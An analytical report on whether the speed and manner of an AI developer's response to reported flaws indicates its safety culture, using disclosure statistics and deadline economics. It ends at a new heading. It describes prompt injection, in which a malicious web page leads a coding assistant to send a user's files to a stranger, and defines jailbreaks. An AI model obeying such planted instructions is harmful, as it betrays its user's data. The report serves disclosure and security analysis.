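# Vulnerability response speed as an indicator of AI developers' safety practice

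## What is a developer's response to a flaw, and why judge safety by it?

Vulnerability response is the work a software maker does after learning of a security flaw in one of its products. The company checks the report, repairs the flaw, gets the repair to users and tells the public about it. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit, and all large software contains some. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build AI models and sell products that run on them. Outside researchers report vulnerabilities to these companies, as they have to other software companies for decades.

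Outsiders can't see much of what makes an AI developer careful or careless, such as what goes into a training run, which test results can delay a release, and who can say no. They can see more of how it handles a reported flaw, which makes that response an appealing proxy for the care they can't measure. A company that repairs flaws quickly, treats the people who report them decently and is frank when something goes wrong may be careful elsewhere too, or it may just have a good security team.

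### One flaw, from discovery to advisory

In a hypothetical case, a researcher discovers that an AI coding assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection, which means it obeys instructions that someone has placed in material it reads. Here the material is a web page, and a malicious page can make the assistant send a user's private files to a stranger.

| Date | Step | Interval | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
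| 2 March | Researcher discovers the flaw | | |
| 6 March | Researcher reports it | Reporting delay | 4 |
| 9 March | Developer acknowledges the report | Acknowledgement time | 3 |
| 20 March | Developer confirms and ranks the flaw | Triage time | 11 |
| 4 May | Developer releases a fix | Repair time | 45 |
| 11 May | Developer publishes an advisory | Publication lag (from the fix) | 7 |
| 25 May | Nearly all users have the fix | Deployment lag (from the fix) | 21 |

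The steps roughly follow those in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. The interval names are plain labels, not an industry standard.

Patch latency is the time from the report of a flaw to the release of a fix, so here it is 3 + 11 + 45 = 59 days. Users were exposed for at least 84 days, from the discovery to the day nearly everyone had the fix, and for longer if an attacker found the flaw before the researcher did.

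A developer can lengthen the reporting delay by making it hard for researchers to find where to report a flaw. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know which reporting channels existed, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and developers often had two or three separate email addresses for different kinds of report. The days a researcher spends looking for the right address add to users' exposure, but patch latency does not include them.

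There is at least a rough norm for how quickly a developer should acknowledge a report. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in the US, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK, suggests two to three business days. It also advises keeping these reports away from ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them.

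Triage means checking that the flaw is real, judging how bad it is and giving it a place in the queue. The vendor can also close the report without a fix at this stage by saying the behaviour is intended, which is called a by-design closure. Some reports are rejected earlier because they are out of scope. Longpre and colleagues note that Google defines four categories of prompt attack but its vulnerability programme accepts only three of them. Reporting forms that ask for more detail speed up triage but put off reporters, and the forms in their survey had between 7 and 53 fields.

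The developer then repairs the flaw. CISA advises suppliers to show the fix to the researcher, who can check that it works, and to search the rest of the product for flaws of the same class. Both steps are good practice but can take time, so a developer can record a faster response by skipping them.

When software runs on customers' own machines, they have to know about a fix before they can install it, which is presumably why CERT/CC puts public awareness ahead of deployment. Many AI products run on the developer's own servers, where the developer can update everyone at once with almost no deployment lag. This removes one practical reason for telling users about the flaw, though anyone whose files leaked before the fix would still want to know.

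An advisory is a vendor's public notice telling users that a flaw existed and what to do about it. It usually includes an identifier from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. CISA lists what an ideal notice contains: a description, the affected versions, the root cause, information for judging the risk, whether attackers have used the flaw, fixes and workarounds, the CVE identifier, and credit to the researcher. The list doesn't include the date of the original report, so a developer could follow it fully and outsiders would still need to get that date from the researcher or a public log of reports to work out the developer's patch latency.

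Most of this happens under coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately first and publishes the details later, usually after a fix. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* defines the term more broadly, to include gathering information from finders, sharing it among the parties who need it and informing the public. Keeping the flaw private protects users while the vendor works on a fix, but it also gives the vendor less reason to hurry. Some finders therefore set a disclosure deadline, a date on which they will publish whether or not a fix exists. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, which in the invented case would have run out on 4 June.

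### Three things called "response"

Speed of repair is the easiest part of a developer's response to measure. The response also includes how the developer treats the reporter and how open it is after an incident, and a developer can do well on one of these and badly on another. The clearest example is the silent fix, where a vendor repairs a flaw and leaves it out of the release notes. The vendor may patch very quickly, but customers who don't know that an update fixes a security flaw are much less likely to install it. CISA tells suppliers to avoid silent fixes.

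How a developer treats a reporter includes whether it replies, keeps them informed, gives them credit and refrains from threats. Legal threats are a concern because testing someone else's system can break anti-hacking laws. CISA therefore recommends a "safe harbor" clause, in which the supplier authorises good-faith research and promises not to sue over it. It also warns against blanket non-disclosure agreements. Many developers run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope. Payment helps because finders have other options. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* tells maintainers that reporters have done them a favour, and that incentives not to report sometimes include cash.

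A developer can welcome reports warmly and still set restrictive terms for them. OpenAI warmly invites researchers to its bug bounty. It separately asks for encrypted reports of security incidents, and requires anyone who sends information this way to share it "unconditionally". Read literally, that would stop a reporter from setting conditions such as a publication date, though OpenAI does not spell this out on the page.

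A curt or evasive reply to a vulnerability report is hard to interpret. *The complaint handler's bind*, a study of how organisations answer criticism, found that defensive replies went together with less organisational learning. The study tentatively suggests that organisations ask staff to answer complaints without giving them the power to change anything, so staff can only reply defensively. Defensiveness may therefore not be what blocks learning. If the explanation is right, readers may learn little from a bad reply about the person who wrote it, but quite a lot about whether anyone with the power to act was paying attention to reports.

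Openness after an incident is measured separately from patch latency. An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy, whereas a vulnerability may never hurt anyone. Detection lag is the time from the start of an incident until the developer notices it, and notification lag is the time from then until the developer tells those affected. For incidents such as those involving AI agents in 2026, these lags may matter more than patch latency.

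All of this concerns reports that a developer receives about its own products. AI developers also report flaws they find in other people's software. In those cases the developer chooses the disclosure deadline, and the patch latency depends on whoever has to write the fix. Google can be both sender and recipient. When Google Project Zero finds a flaw in Chrome or Android, it files the report through the same procedure an outsider would use, and the patch latency is Google's own. Reporting a thousand flaws in other companies' code shows skill and perhaps public spirit, but it is not evidence of how long a developer leaves its own users exposed.

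### The case for the proxy

Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk when nobody outside is watching. An international nuclear safety advisory group introduced the phrase in 1986 after reviewing the Chernobyl accident. In IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes that ensure that, as an overriding priority, safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

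The nuclear advisers faced the same measurement problem that outsiders have with AI developers. Attitudes are intangible, and every plant operator was likely to insist that it already had the right ones. The advisers therefore assumed that attitudes leave tangible traces. For a power plant, they listed traces such as the number of pending work orders and the strength of the corrective response after an event. An unfixed vulnerability report is much like a pending work order. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* lists traits of a positive culture that match vulnerability response even more closely, including identifying problems promptly, correcting them in proportion to their significance, and letting people raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

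The argument for judging safety by a developer's response to flaws is that the response is at least partly visible and requires a sacrifice to do well. It has dates, which are harder to spin than a company's descriptions of itself. Engineers who are fixing an old flaw also aren't building the next feature, which is why CISA tells suppliers to put serious fixes ahead of new features. A company can write a fine safety policy without giving up anything. The US National Security Agency, a co-author of the CISA guidance, also treats the response as evidence, saying that a robust disclosure programme "demonstrates a supplier's commitment to protecting customers" (NSA, 2026).

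A developer's response to a flaw matters mainly because it depends on habits the company would also need if an internal tester found an alarming result a week before a model's launch. Someone has to take bad news seriously from a stranger with no standing in the company. Someone has to own the problem, and even finding the right development team can be difficult, a problem CISA tells suppliers to look for when they review their response times. And someone has to finish the repair after the initial urgency has faded. If a company can't do this for a well-documented bug, there is little reason to expect it to do so for an ambiguous warning with a release date at stake.

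Response speed is also practical to study because measuring it does not require questioning a developer's employees. *Unobtrusive indicators of culture for organizations* (Reader, Gillespie and colleagues, 2020) reviewed attempts to judge an organisation's culture in this way. Such measures avoid the flattering answers that staff may give in surveys, and they let researchers compare many organisations over long periods. Gaps between what an organisation professes and what it does can be especially revealing. When a developer publishes a target for fixing flaws, researchers can compare that target with its record.

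### The case against

A developer can have an excellent security team and still make careless decisions about training and release, because different people make those decisions under different pressures. The security team has established methods, a named reporter waiting for an answer and often a deadline that someone else has set. A decision to shorten safety testing by two weeks doesn't face the same pressure, because nobody outside the developer files a report about it.

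Postponing a flagship model may also cost a developer far more than pulling three engineers off a feature to patch a flaw. According to the NRC, the traits of a safety culture show particularly when safety conflicts with production, schedule or cost. Patching involves such a conflict, but with little money at stake, so a company that reliably patches flaws may still refuse to postpone a flagship model for safety.

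Research on organisations gives the objection some support. Critics of the whole idea of a single "culture", as Reader and colleagues recount, argue that organisations consist of fragmented sub-cultures that vary from team to team. Hospitals offer a parallel. *From Safety Culture Assessment to Organisational Priorities*, a study of Spanish surgical departments, found strong teamwork inside clinical units alongside weak coordination across services and weak organisational support. A visitor who judged one of those hospitals by its best operating team would have come away with the wrong idea of the hospital. (Surgical departments are a long way from AI laboratories, so this shows that such a split can happen and nothing about how common it is among developers.)

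Safety culture, by definition, concerns how a company behaves when nobody outside is watching, but a developer's response to an outside researcher is watched by someone who may publish. That response may be among the least representative things a developer does about safety. A company could also run the process by rote, meeting every target without asking why the same kind of flaw keeps coming back. The IAEA's nuclear advisers warned that good practices are essential but not sufficient if people apply them mechanically.

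The two sides agree about most of the facts. They disagree about whether a company treats a worrying evaluation the way it treats a bug report. Settling that requires testing the proxy against evidence.

### Validity, gaming and added information

Validity is the degree to which a measure tracks what it is meant to stand for. A developer's response to flaws is a valid measure of its safety practice only if developers who respond well also tend to be more careful in training, testing and release, judged on separate evidence. Such measures have a middling record in general. Reader and colleagues found 135 indicators of culture in 35 articles and rated 48% of them as having good or promising validity. Indicators drawn from organisational practices, as patch latency would be, were less well established than those drawn from text. *Safety Culture Indicators* had experts rate a long list of candidates,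 kept only 27, and concluded that many of the rest had been created with little or no evaluation.

Response speed can be a valid but weak measure of how careful a developer is, and a slow record can be stronger evidence than a fast one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all developers are careful, that 80% of careful developers fix flaws quickly, and that 60% of careless ones do too because they have hired good security staff. A fast record then raises the probability that a developer is careful from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%, while a slow record lowers it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 33%.

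A measure resists gaming if a developer can't improve its score without improving its practice. In the invented case, starting the clock at triage instead of at the report would take 14 days off the patch latency without making any user safer. The risk of gaming grows as more depends on the score. *Quality Indicators as Tools for Clinical Governance in Healthcare*, a review of equivalent measures in medicine, warns that rankings and financial incentives may lead to distortion or gaming, and favours using indicators to trigger investigations.

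Added information is what an observer learns from the measure beyond everything else already known about a developer, including its published safety policies, test results, past incidents and size. If quick repair only reflects how many security engineers a company employs, and the headcount is public, patch latency adds nothing, however well it correlates with safety. This test can conflict with validity, because a measure that agrees closely with the existing evidence will look valid but may be redundant. A measure that disagrees with that evidence is detecting either something new about safety or something other than safety.

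## How fast do software vendors fix flaws, and do deadlines speed them up?

When an outside researcher reports a flaw privately and sets a deadline, vendors typically take two to four months to release a fix. This is the obvious benchmark for an AI developer's patch latency. Deadlines seem to make vendors faster, though there is less evidence for this than one might expect for such a common practice. Deadlines also make latency harder to interpret, because a vendor that fixes every flaw on day 88 of 90 may be responding to the deadline more than following its own practices.

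### Project Zero's figures

Schoen (2022), of Google Project Zero, reviewed the 376 flaws that the team reported under its 90-day deadline between January 2019 and December 2021. Vendors had fixed 351 (93.4%) and marked another 14 (3.7%) as "WontFix", meaning they declined to repair them. The other 11 were still open, 8 of them past the deadline. A vendor that expects to finish shortly after day 90 can request a 14-day grace period.

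The breakdown by vendor covers 346 of the fixed flaws.

| Vendor | Fixed flaws | By day 90 | In the grace period | Later | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 73 | 7 | 4 | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 61 | 15 | 4 | 83 |
| Google | 56 | 53 | 2 | 1 | 44 |
| Linux | 25 | 24 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| Adobe | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 65 |
| Mozilla | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 46 |
| Samsung | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 72 |
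| Oracle | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 109 |
| Others | 55 | 48 | 3 | 4 | 44 |
| All | 346 | 294 | 34 | 18 | 61 |

Schoen reports that the average time to fix a flaw fell to 52 days in 2021, from about 80 three years earlier. The yearly averages in the data are 67 days for flaws reported in 2019, 54 for 2020 and 52 for 2021, so the 80-day figure must come from before the period studied.

About two-thirds of the fall in average fix time since 2019 comes from a mixed group of smaller recipients, whose average dropped from 63 days to 29. That group has dozens of members, and Schoen concedes that its improvement may reflect a change in what the researchers chose to examine. For Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux together, the average fell only from 68 days to 62 when the 2019 mix of reports is held fixed.

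Schoen also notes that the samples are small, so differences between vendors may be noise, and that individual researchers pick their own targets. Vendors may also handle Project Zero's reports unusually quickly, because they trust them and know that the team will publish. Google Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of those without a deadline. An ordinary researcher reporting to the same companies would probably wait longer than 61 days for a fix.

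The lifetime totals look similar. By 29 July 2025 the team had recorded 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline and had published 95 of them when no patch was available, so it puts the share fixed in time at 95.5%. The total excludes flaws that vendors declined to fix, which makes the success rate look slightly better.

### A decade of Zero Day Initiative advisories

Trend Micro, a security company, runs the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from independent researchers, reports them to vendors and allows 120 days for a fix. Its advisories give the dates of report and release. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,417 of the initiative's 14,738 advisories, drawing on every quarter since 2016. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

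Surprisingly, the yearly median fix times show neither the slowdown one might expect from a larger workload nor the speedup one might expect from AI-written patches. Vendors had far more to fix in 2026. The CVE catalogue gained 89,749 entries between January and October, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025, and the monthly count nearly quadrupled over those ten months of 2026. The share that issuers and agencies rated critical or high also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026.

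The flat trend in the medians may hide a recent slowdown. The medians cover only fixed cases and leave out censored reports, meaning those still unfixed at the time of counting. Lbath and colleagues also sampled by release date. If reports surge, the quick fixes appear first and the slow ones in later quarters, so a slowdown that began in 2026 could take a while to become visible. The most recent quarter has the highest median of the series, 148 days, but it covers only six weeks and 28 fixed cases, so it could be the start of a slowdown or just noise.

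None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system with the discovery, so the sample shows how vendors treated flaws credited to people in a year when AI was finding many others. Chrome's public bug tracker includes some reports that name an AI system as the finder. Google fixed Chrome flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Flaws credited to an AI system took 16 to 26 days, possibly because the reports came with better proofs or suggested patches, or because the flaws were simpler.

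### Packages that language-model projects depend on

AI projects also inherit flaws from other people's code. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) covers 890 known vulnerabilities in the Python packages used by 52 open-source language-model projects. The package maintainers fixed 68.9% of these vulnerabilities before they became public and 28% afterwards, and never fixed the other 3.1%. Fixes made after publication took a median of 25 days, or 15 days for critical flaws.

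Those 25 days can't be compared with Project Zero's 61 to show that open-source maintainers are quicker, because Liu and colleagues counted from publication, not from the private report. Their figure measures how long users spent with a public flaw and no fix, rather than patch latency as the term is used here. Three packages, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible, also account for 71% of the vulnerabilities in the sample, and one TensorFlow release fixed 117 low-severity flaws at once.

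A language-model project then has to adopt the fixed version of the package. The median update came 11 days after the fix, but this figure covers only updates that happened, so most projects may have done very little. Only 9 of the 52 projects had merged any change that dealt with a vulnerability, and of the 33 that listed their dependencies in a configuration file, 25 allowed at least one version with a known flaw.

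### Why a deadline might work

The economic argument for deadlines is that a vendor bears the whole cost of repairing a flaw quickly, while its customers bear most of the damage from a slow repair. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled this in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. A coordinator acting in the public interest decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor, knowing this, decides when to release a patch. Without a deadline, the vendor typically releases the patch later than would be best for society. The coordinator can improve the outcome by shortening the period of secrecy, and in some cases the vendor then releases its patch exactly when that period ends.

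A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a repair in *t* days costs the vendor *k/t*, so faster repairs cost more, and that an unpublished flaw does *d* of damage to customers each day. The total cost to society, *k/t + dt*, is smallest at *t = √(k/d)*. A vendor that bears only a share *s* of the damage minimises *k/t + sdt* instead, and chooses *t = √(k/(sd))*. If *s* is a quarter, the vendor takes twice as long as is best for society, for example 80 days instead of 40.

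Now add a deadline, and suppose that publication makes the daily damage nine times as large. If the flaw were public from the start, the vendor would want to finish three times as fast, on about day 27. The effect of the deadline then depends on where it falls:

- If the deadline is anywhere between day 27 and day 80, the vendor releases on the deadline itself. Finishing earlier costs more than it saves, and finishing later is too damaging. A deadline of 40 days produces the ideal result.
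- If the deadline is day 10, the vendor still finishes on about day 27, and users spend 17 days exposed to a flaw that everyone can read about.
- If the deadline is day 120, the vendor finishes on day 80, as it would have done anyway.

So a deadline can be too short as well as too long, and the right length depends on how hard the flaw is to fix and how much harm publishing it adds. The people who set deadlines don't know either precisely. Arora, Telang and Xu also let the vendor choose the quality of the patch in their model, and found that keeping a flaw secret longer does not always lead to a better patch.

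The model also assumes that the vendor believes the threat. If a finder routinely fails to enforce its deadlines, the vendor can go back to taking 80 days.

### The evidence that disclosure speeds up fixes

The coordination centre CERT/CC has long published flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor has a patch. It sometimes publishes earlier or later, for example when attackers are already using a flaw or when the repair requires a change to a technical standard. The main statistical test of whether publication makes vendors patch faster uses CERT/CC's records.

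In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang combined CERT/CC's data with data from SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities. They modelled the chance that a vendor would patch a still-unpatched flaw at any given moment, and found that publishing the flaw made that chance nearly two and a half times as high. For example, if the chance rose from 1% to 2.5% a day, the time needed for half of such flaws to be patched would fall from 69 days to about 27.

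The effect is large, and the researchers found consistent results in a second dataset. Vendors fixed severe flaws faster. They were slower when someone other than CERT/CC had published the flaw, which suggests that their speed depends partly on who is applying the pressure.

The estimate's main weakness is that publication was not randomly assigned. People may be more likely to publish a flaw that attackers are already using, and an attack would speed up the vendor's fix anyway. Statistical controls for severity only partly correct for this. The data also come from the early 2000s, when many vendors had little or no security staff. Finally, the estimate measures the effect of publication itself, whereas most deadlines work through the threat of publication. A vendor that fixes a flaw on day 60 to avoid publication on day 90 has responded to the deadline, even though the flaw was never public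 while unpatched.

Google Project Zero's experience is more direct evidence about the threat of publication. For over a decade before the team existed, Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date, and Project Zero recalls that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. After the team introduced its deadline, one vendor became 40% faster at fixing flaws in the same product over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These before-and-after comparisons fit the economic argument, but they come from the people who designed the policy. The whole industry was also getting better at security during that period, so vendors that faced no deadline might have improved too.

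Part of the speedup from deadlines may also come from delaying other fixes. If vendors put Project Zero's reports ahead of others, a study that looks only at flaws with deadlines will miss those delays. Project Zero responds that more researchers should set deadlines, so that vendors have to rank flaws by how serious they are. This seems right, though a vendor with a fixed number of engineers can't speed up every fix if every report is urgent.

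### Rushed fixes and exposed users

Opponents of deadlines worry that rushed vendors will write bad patches. Willis, explaining Project Zero's policy for 2020, complained of vendors "papering over the cracks" and accepted that pressure for speed might make this worse. An incomplete patch counts as a fix in most latency figures, even though attackers may need only a small change to get around it.

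Before 2020 the team published a flaw's details when it was fixed or on day 90, whichever came first. If a vendor fixed a flaw on day 20, the details could be published that day, before most customers had installed the update. The 2020 trial moved publication to day 90 regardless of when the flaw was fixed. This gave the same vendor's customers 70 days to update, and vendors could use the full 90 days to look for related flaws. The team now publishes 30 days after the fix if the vendor meets the deadline. Each policy gives vendors a different incentive to fix flaws quickly, so figures from before and after a policy change are not strictly comparable, even when the team and its 90-day deadline stay the same.

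The other worry is that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Google Project Zero replies that the short-term effect on attackers is roughly neutral. It usually publishes only one of several flaws that an attack would need, and building a working attack from it takes a lot of skilled work. Anyone able to do that work could probably find another way in. Patches also tend to arrive soon after a missed deadline, which leaves attackers little time to use the flaw.

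This was a good argument when writing exploits required scarce experts, but AI has undermined part of it. Lbath and colleagues report that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, wrote working browser exploits within hours from public patches. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases from information that was public at the time. So far, real attackers have not visibly sped up. The median time from a flaw's CVE entry to its listing in CISA's catalogue of flaws known to be exploited has stayed at 2 to 5 days since 2022. If attackers do speed up, publishing unfixed flaws will become more dangerous. Leaving flaws unfixed will too, because an attacker with a good model may not need anyone to publish them.

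### Does latency measure the vendor or the deadline?

A second vendor in the invented example cares more about its customers and bears half of their damage, while the first bears a quarter. Without a deadline, the second vendor would fix the flaw on day 57 and the first on day 80. A 90-day deadline changes neither date, so an observer can see which vendor is more careful. Under a 45-day deadline, both release on day 45 and the observer can no longer tell them apart. A deadline that speeds up fixes can therefore make latency a poor measure of how careful a vendor is.

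Real vendors do bunch around deadlines. The Zero Day Initiative allows 120 days, and its yearly medians run from 96 to 119. Project Zero allows 90 days, and its average is 61. (One is a median and the other an average, and the two programmes report different kinds of flaw, so the deadlines explain only some of the gap.)

Project Zero's grace period gives a cleaner test of whether deadlines speed up fixes. Between February 2015 and July 2025, according to Google Project Zero, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days. They fixed 238 of the remaining 298 in the next two weeks. Had they kept fixing the same average share of open flaws each day as in the first 90 days, they would have fixed about 75. Part of the increase has other explanations. The team grants the extension only to vendors that promise to finish within it, and a fix that has been under way for three months is naturally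 closer to completion than a new one. Even so, the size of the increase is hard to explain without the deadline.

Vendors facing the same deadline still take very different amounts of time to fix flaws. Under Project Zero's 90-day limit, Linux averaged 25 days and Microsoft 83. The difference is partly due to how each product reaches its users. For open-source browsers, Schoen could separate the time taken to write a public patch from the time taken to ship it.

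| Browser | Flaws | Report to public patch (days) | Public patch to release (days) | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 40 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 29.9 |
| Firefox | 8 | 16.6 | 21.1 | 37.8 |
| WebKit (Apple) | 27 | 11.6 | 61.1 | 72.7 |

Apple's engineers wrote their patches faster than Mozilla's, but Apple's users waited almost twice as long to get them because Apple ships WebKit fixes with updates to the whole operating system. Mozilla holds back its patches so that attackers have less time to study them before release. Schoen suspects that Microsoft's monthly "Patch Tuesday" explains much of the company's slowness and heavy use of the grace period.

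A company's response speed can vary by product. Google took an average of 30 days to fix flaws in Chrome and 72 days in its Pixel phones, although the Pixel average covers only six flaws. It is more plausible that phones are slower to update than that Google is less careful about them, which suggests that latency doesn't directly measure a company's attitude to safety.

A fair comparison of AI developers therefore needs similar products and the same deadline. A fix on day 20 of a 90-day deadline is more informative than a fix on day 88, because the deadline is unlikely to have prompted it. A missed deadline is also informative, since the developer let the flaw be published rather than finish the fix. A developer that runs its product on its own servers doesn't have to wait for a monthly release, so a 60-day latency that would be unremarkable for an operating system is harder to excuse for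 a chatbot.

### Why deadlines are shrinking

Anthropic and OpenAI also set terms for other companies, because their models now find flaws in software written by others. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced in November that vendors would get 30 days instead of 90 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and 45 days for the rest. The change applies to reports sent from 1 January 2027. If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch instead of 45. The seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using stays the same.

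The deadlines in use now vary widely.

| Who reports the flaw | Time before publication without a fix |
|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, plus up to 14 days' grace |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days |
| Anthropic, reports sent before 2027 | 90 days |
| Anthropic, reports sent from 2027 | 30 days if high or critical severity, otherwise 45 |

Anthropic argues that keeping a flaw secret for 90 days works only if nobody else finds it, and that this has become less likely. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held, previously unknown flaws each year. At that rate, a given flaw has about a 1.4% chance of being rediscovered within 90 days. Cutting the period to 30 days lowers the chance to about 0.5%, which hardly seems worth the strain on maintainers. If AI has made rediscovery ten times as frequent (an invented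 figure), the chances become roughly 13% and 5%, and the shorter deadline seems much more sensible.

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how often different parties now find the same flaw independently. Anthropic reports seeing more of this rediscovery as models improve but gives no number, and other evidence also suggests an increase. Three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a widely used programming language, within six weeks of one another in 2026, and attackers tried to use it before the agreed publication date. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public. In June, the security firm VulnCheck, which has reviewed Anthropic's reports, noticed that some patches were older than Anthropic's report of the flaw. One was in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, where another finder had already supplied the fix.

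Anthropic's second reason is that models can now help write the fixes. This is true, and the company promises to include a patch or mitigation with its reports where it can. But the Zero Day Initiative's medians show no sign yet that vendors as a group have become faster. The policy allows for cases where 30 days is unrealistic, such as critical infrastructure and changes to internet standards. It also exempts AI findings that no person has reviewed, and Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to them.

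Anthropic hasn't always enforced its existing deadline. It is holding high- and critical-severity reports that are more than 90 days old, past the limit in its current policy, and is giving those maintainers 30 more days before it publishes. Project Zero, by comparison, had extended its deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases. Leniency towards overworked volunteers may well be kind, but a vendor that has seen 90 days pass without consequence has less reason to believe Anthropic will publish after another 30.

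OpenAI takes a much looser approach. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (September 2025), which predates the surge in AI-found flaws, doesn't commit to strict timelines, and OpenAI usually publishes only once the vendor or maintainer agrees. It reserves the right to publish without agreement, for instance when attackers are using the flaw or the vendor has not acted with appropriate diligence. A vendor is under less pressure when a report comes from OpenAI than when the same report comes from Anthropic, so anyone comparing vendors' response times would need to know who reported each flaw.

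Anthropic has a separate policy for the reports it receives about its own products, but the 30-day deadline it gives others is still a convenient standard for judging its own record.

### The backlog of AI-found flaws

Most of Anthropic's reports come out of Project Glasswing, which it launched in April 2026 to give partners access to its Mythos model for finding flaws in critical software. The company also scans open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. Anthropic (2026) gave the following totals on its dashboard on 2 November:

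| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by its models | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger. This was just 15 more than in September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings. Poireault (2026) brought the criticism to a wider audience in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked VulnCheck's figures against the dashboard and concluded that the criticism was only partly justified.

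Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about, so it is more useful to compare patches with reported flaws than with all findings. By Anthropic's own count, 629 of 5,087 reported flaws have been patched, or 12%. Dividing 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings gives only 0.6%, which unfairly counts unreported flaws against maintainers. KIberblick also notes that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits any fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly in their own products.

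The share of flaws patched has risen since May, when a message on the Openwall (2026) mailing list quoted an earlier version of the dashboard, with 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched, or 6%. But by 2 November, every flaw in the May total was at least 164 days old, well past a 90-day deadline. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those older flaws, 967 of the 1,596 would still have had none. Some of the 967 will be duplicates or flaws that the maintainer decided not to fix. The record is still bad, and a median calculated only from fixed flaws would not show it.

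Some of the delay comes before maintainers hear about a flaw. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explained in October that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by hand because it had too few people. Its new service sends findings to maintainers who sign up, which leaves some of the checking to them. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from the service did not describe vulnerabilities.

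How a report arrives seems to matter a lot. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed 25% of the flaws that Anthropic sent after outside review, but only 5% of those it sent directly. Maintainers fixed 82 of the 87 flaws reported by Big Sleep, a Google AI system that sends far fewer reports. Low fix rates for bulk reports predate language models. Between 2019 and 2023, Linux kernel developers fixed 26% of the reports from syzbot, an automated bug-finder, within 90 days. The programmes' reports differ in age, severity and accuracy, so the method of delivery can't fully explain the differences in fix rates.

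A shorter deadline won't do much to speed up fixes by a volunteer who has 40 reports to handle and a day job. In the economic model, deadlines speed up vendors that could fix flaws faster but would prefer not to. Large companies fit that description better, and several now repair their own code much faster. In May Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. AI developers are in the same position with their own products. They have the engineers, the money and the earliest access to the models that find and repair flaws, so a long delay is harder to explain by lack of capacity.

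## What counts as a fix when the flaw is in a model's behaviour?

Measuring patch latency requires deciding which day the fix arrived. For an ordinary coding error, this is usually obvious. If a program doesn't check whether a user may open a file, every attempt to open someone else's file succeeds until the developer adds the check, after which every attempt fails. Vendors sometimes ship incomplete patches, but a tester can show what is missing and the developer can add it.

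Flaws in a model's behaviour rarely have such a date. The two main kinds are prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions that turn the system against its user, and jailbreaks, in which an attacker, normally the user, gets the model to give output its developer trained it to refuse. Neither comes from a line of code that an engineer can correct. The developer can retrain the model or screen its inputs, which makes the attack succeed less often but seldom stops it altogether.

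### "Fixed on day 5"

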